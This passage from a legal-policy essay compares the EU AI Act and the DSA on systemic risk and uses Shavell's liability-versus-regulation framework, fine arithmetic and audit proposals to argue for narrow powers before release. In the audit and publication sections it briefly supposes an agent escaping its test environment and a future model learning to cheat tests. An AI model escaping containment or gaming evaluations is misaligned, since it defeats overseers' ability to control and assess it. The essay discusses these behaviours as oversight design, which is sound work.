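Hacker and colleagues would prefer the third meaning but conclude that the law uses the second. Under that meaning, a serious risk would not be systemic if old and new models posed it equally.

Hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact, are a good test of their argument. Hacker and colleagues cite research that found a hallucination rate of 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for the more advanced GPT-4. Both models are now old, but if better models continue to make fewer errors, it is hard to call the risk specific to the best ones. One possible answer is that people believe a better model's errors more readily. Suppose that users act on 10% of the older model's false answers and 25% of the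 newer one's:

40% × 10% = 4% of answers lead to a mistaken action

29% × 25% ≈ 7% of answers lead to a mistaken action

With these invented figures for trust, the newer model does more damage even though it is wrong less often. A developer could therefore treat hallucinations as a systemic risk, and the code of practice mentions them as something developers should consider. But the AI Office would need evidence of how users react before it could insist that developers treat them this way.

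The DSA avoids this difficulty. If a chatbot in a designated service invents facts about a candidate, the company has to consider the effect on elections, however advanced the model is. But the DSA's duties cover only the designated service, not the same model licensed by a hospital or a separate chatbot with 10 million users. Hacker and colleagues are right that the DSA describes this risk better, but it does not necessarily cover more of the harm.

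The European Commission has softened the AI Act's focus on the most advanced models. In its answers of March 2025, it wrote that systemic risks can also come from "other models that have an equivalent impact". This supports designating a less advanced model, but the legal definition still contains the word "specific".

Hacker and colleagues propose separating two questions that the Act combines: what counts as a systemic risk, and which developers should have extra duties. Legislators could limit the duties by training compute, test scores or company size for practical reasons, without implying that other models are harmless. This change is sensible because, under the Act, a model's risk can stop counting as systemic when a competitor releases a better model.

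Both laws also focus on one company at a time, so they can miss risks that several companies create together. Hacker and colleagues give the example of institutions whose models were trained on similar data and all react the same way to market stress.

The DSA's breadth also has a drawback. Palumbo describes the powers that both laws give companies as "quasi-regulatory". To protect "civic discourse", a platform might restrict lawful posts with little legal basis beyond its own risk assessment. A broad definition suits a duty to investigate and publish, because outsiders can then dispute the company's choices, but it would be dangerous as the basis for a power to block a product. Officials could accuse almost any popular chatbot of harming civic discourse, so a power to stop a release needs a shorter list of more specific harms.

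### Shavell's four considerations

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) names four considerations for choosing between regulating a danger in advance and making the injurer pay afterwards: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would hold the injurer to account, and what each system costs to run. These considerations lead to different answers for unsafe phone chargers sold on an online marketplace and for an AI model that helps someone release a deadly pathogen.

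Liability has an advantage over regulation when the company knows more than the regulator. Shavell (2005) explains in *Liability for Accidents* that under strict liability, where an injurer pays whether or not it was careless, a court only has to measure the harm, and the company can work out the cheapest precautions for itself. A regulator, or a court deciding whether a company was negligent, has to know which precautions are worth their cost. A marketplace knows its sellers better than officials do, although officials can learn a lot by buying and testing products such as chargers.

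AI developers also know more than officials, but they do not know how likely a catastrophe is. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of lawsuits gives developers a reason not to investigate or disclose risks, while society depends on them to discover those risks. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could provide for higher damages against developers that had not used independent evaluators, but doubts that this would be enough.

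The ability to pay favours regulation when the harm could exceed everything the company owns. A large marketplace can pay for the fires that faulty chargers cause. No developer could pay for a pandemic. Suppose that a catastrophe would cost €100 billion, that a safeguard costing €50 million would cut its probability from 0.2% to 0.1%, and that the developer has assets of €20 billion:

Benefit of the safeguard to society: 0.1% × €100 billion = €100 million

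Benefit to the developer: 0.1% × €20 billion = €20 million

The safeguard is worth twice its cost to society, but a developer that thought only about damages would not buy it.

One remedy is to charge companies in advance for the harm they are expected to cause. In Shavell's example, a firm with $100,000 could not pay for a $1 million accident, but it could pay a $10,000 tax on a 1% chance of that accident. This works only if the state can estimate the expected harm, and nobody can do that reliably for an AI catastrophe.

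Another remedy, proposed in Oxford Law Blogs (2025), would make leading developers jointly liable for catastrophic damage that one of them could not afford to pay for, much as American insurers' guaranty associations share the cost when an insurer fails. Each developer would then have a reason to care about its competitors' safety. But a careful company might have to pay for decisions it could not control, and even the whole industry might be unable to pay for the worst disasters.

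A company that cannot pay damages can also become more reckless after an accident. Ramakrishnan describes a developer that expects one lawsuit to bankrupt it. With little left to lose, it may take on a riskier project to try to earn enough to survive.

Companies also escape liability when nobody sues them successfully. Someone who pays €15 for a dangerous charger and throws it away will rarely go to court, so the threat of damages can be too weak even when the marketplace could easily afford them. After a pandemic, many people would be willing to sue, but they would have to show which model had helped the attacker, who might have used several models or one that anyone can download. The legal questions become harder still when the victims, the attacker and the developer are in different countries. Tran (2026) argues in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that scholars and institutions have paid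 too little attention to who should be responsible for AI harms that cross borders and how victims would be compensated.

Liability costs less to administer than regulation when accidents are rare, because courts do no work until harm occurs, while a regulator has to be paid every year. This advantage is smaller than usual for AI, since only a few companies make the most capable models and a modest staff can supervise them. For chargers, regulation costs less, because testing a few hundred products is much less expensive than hearing thousands of small claims.

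Regulators can rely mostly on ex post powers for chargers. They can test products, fine the marketplace, and test again the following year. Each mistake does limited harm and produces evidence that helps prevent the next one.

A rare AI catastrophe is different because the size of the harm outweighs the other considerations. Knowledge and cost both give some support to liability, but liability deters very little when nobody can pay the damages. This argument supports powers to act before harm occurs only where the damages could exceed what developers can pay, so it does not justify holding back a model that might occasionally give bad tax advice.

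Governments can combine regulation before harm with liability after it. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, finds that using both is generally better, because regulators lack knowledge and injurers may avoid a lawsuit or be unable to pay. For AI, a regulator could require minimum safeguards against the worst risks and leave smaller harms to the courts. The threat of damages would still encourage developers to exceed the minimum when they knew of a cheap precaution that officials did not know about.

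### When a fine is too small

A fine can deter a company where damages cannot, because an authority can fine it for a poor risk assessment before anyone suffers harm. But the company may still profit from the breach. Suppose that a developer with a turnover of €20 billion can launch a model 30 days early by cutting short its safety tests, and that each extra day of sales brings €10 million in profit. Suppose also that there is a 20% chance that the Commission will discover and prove the breach. If it then imposed the maximum fine:

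Gain from the early release: 30 × €10 million = €300 million

Expected fine: €20 billion × 3% × 20% = €120 million

On average the developer is €180 million better off for breaking the law. Apart from the 3% maximum, all these figures are invented, but the method shows how likely detection must be before the fine outweighs the gain:

€300 million ÷ (€20 billion × 3%) = 50%

Better detection would therefore help, if the Commission were willing to impose the maximum. Its fine on AliExpress was only about 0.46% of Alibaba's turnover. At that rate:

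€20 billion × 0.46% = €92 million

This is less than a third of the gain, so the fine would fail to deter even if detection were certain.

Fines based on the previous year's turnover are also a weak deterrent for fast-growing companies. A small start-up that raised €500 million with the help of an early release could treat the AI Act's €15 million maximum fine as a minor expense.

Ex ante powers can change this calculation in two ways. Officials who examined the raw test results before launch would be more likely to notice that the developer had cut the tests short. If the chance of detection rose from 20% to 90%, the expected fine at the maximum rate would rise to €540 million, well above the gain, but at the AliExpress rate it would still be only about €83 million. A power to hold back the release until the tests were complete would remove the gain, so the size of the fine would matter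 much less.

The calculation leaves out other reasons to obey the law. Ramakrishnan cites research suggesting that the reputational damage from lawsuits deters companies more than the financial loss. A developer might also lose staff, or customers who need a reliable supplier. These losses depend on people learning about the breach, which is a further reason to publish the results of enforcement.

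### The case against stronger powers before release

The most obvious drawback of powers used before harm occurs is that they can delay useful models. If a model can speed up medical research, every month that officials hold it back harms the patients who would have benefited. Delay can also reduce safety. Ramakrishnan notes that a model that finds software flaws may help people defending computers more than it helps attackers.

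Legislators could limit delays by letting a company release its model if the authority had not objected within, say, 30 days. Officials can also end a mistaken delay, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. This argument for waiting is weaker for a model that runs only on the developer's own computers, because the developer can still add safeguards or switch it off. The case for waiting is therefore strongest for models that anyone can download, and for harms that could happen within days of a release.

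A more serious objection is that officials will make mistakes. They know less than the developer and may block a safe model or approve a dangerous one. They also have a reason to be too cautious, since the public would blame them for a disaster but might never notice the benefits lost to a delay. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, notes that experts disagree about whether the danger is imminent or exaggerated, and that some fear early regulation would stifle useful innovation.

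Without powers to act before harm occurs, officials would leave these judgements to the developer, which has a financial interest in the answer, or to a court years later. Courts make mistakes too, and fear of unpredictable damages can also discourage companies from trying new things. Officials could make fewer errors by deciding narrower questions than whether a model is safe, such as whether the company ran the required tests for long enough, whether outsiders got the same results, and whether its security would stop the attackers it had named. Approval on those grounds should not protect the company from a later lawsuit, because it would show only that the company had met the minimum requirements.

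Prior approval could also entrench the largest companies, which already have lawyers and evaluators. Exempting small companies would protect competition but could leave a very capable model outside the rules, as California's revenue threshold does. A better answer would be to require the same tests for equally dangerous models and pay for them with a levy on turnover. If developers with a combined turnover of €100 billion shared a testing budget of €50 million:

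€50 million ÷ €100 billion = 0.05% of turnover

A start-up with a turnover of €50 million would pay €25,000. It would still have to survive the wait, which could be difficult with little cash, so strict deadlines would matter most to companies like this.

These objections are good reasons to keep an ex ante power narrow and to let companies appeal quickly. They are less convincing as reasons to have no such power, because the main alternatives fail in the cases where the harm would be largest.

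### What AI supervision could borrow from the DSA

Yearly audits would be a useful addition to the AI Act. The code of practice normally requires outsiders to test a model, but does not require an independent auditor to check whether the company followed its own safety framework. An auditor could establish whether testers had the time and access the company claimed, whether managers saw the worrying results, and whether staff dealt with warnings that an agent had escaped its test environment. DSA auditors have been most willing to fail companies on concrete duties like these. AI auditors would probably be less helpful in deciding whether the remaining risk was acceptable, since no agreed standard exists.

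AI supervision should not copy the DSA's practice of letting companies choose their own auditors. This practice makes auditors depend on the companies they audit, and the problem could be worse in AI, where the pool of experts is small. Ramakrishnan observes that former employees of the leading developers founded many of the main independent testing organisations and make up much of their staff, and that some probably still own shares in those developers. These organisations also rely on developers to give them access to models voluntarily. The AI Office could choose the auditor, collect the fee from the developer and guarantee access by law, so that an auditor would not lose work by writing a critical report.

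Security concerns would limit who could audit a model. An auditor who saw its weights, or the prompts that drew out instructions for making a pathogen, would become a target for thieves. To reduce this risk, auditors could work on the developer's computers at its offices and take no copies away. A small group with security clearance could examine the most dangerous results, while ordinary auditors checked the rest. These precautions would make audits slower and more expensive, but not impossible.

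Publication of the kind expected from very large online platforms could be extended to AI models more easily than the AI Act's reliance on summaries suggests. A company can explain, without helping an attacker, how it chose its risk limits, how long it tested a model, how uncertain the results were and which commitments it broke. It should withhold working instructions for weapons, unrepaired security flaws and the details of tests that a future model could learn to cheat. The AI Office already receives the unredacted documents, so it could check whether each omission was necessary. Without that check, a company could use security as an excuse to hide embarrassing results.

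The DSA's timetable would be much too slow for AI models, because a developer may replace its model more than once in the roughly 15 months that the first platforms took to publish their reports. A public report on a model should come out when the model is released and be updated when the audit is complete.

Ramakrishnan's argument about liability also shows a drawback of publication. If plaintiffs can use every published doubt against a company, its lawyers will advise it to write down fewer. The platforms' risk assessments already leave out awkward figures that the companies had collected for themselves. Minimum tests, unannounced checks of internal records and penalties for failing to investigate would make it harder for companies to keep quiet about risks.

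Access for researchers would add most on harms that develop through everyday use, where the AI Act is weakest. The code already gives some independent evaluators access to models, but testing a model does not show how millions of people use it. Under rules like the DSA's, vetted researchers could study how often users seek medical advice, whether a chatbot gives worse answers in smaller languages, or whether people who talk to it every day become more isolated.

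Such data would need stronger protection than most social media data, because people tell chatbots things they would never post. Researchers could send questions to the developer and receive only totals, or study conversations inside a secure system after staff had removed names and other identifying details. Removing names is not always enough, since a long conversation about an illness or a divorce can still identify someone. Where that risk is too high, researchers could recruit volunteers who agree to share their conversations, although volunteers may use chatbots differently from other people.
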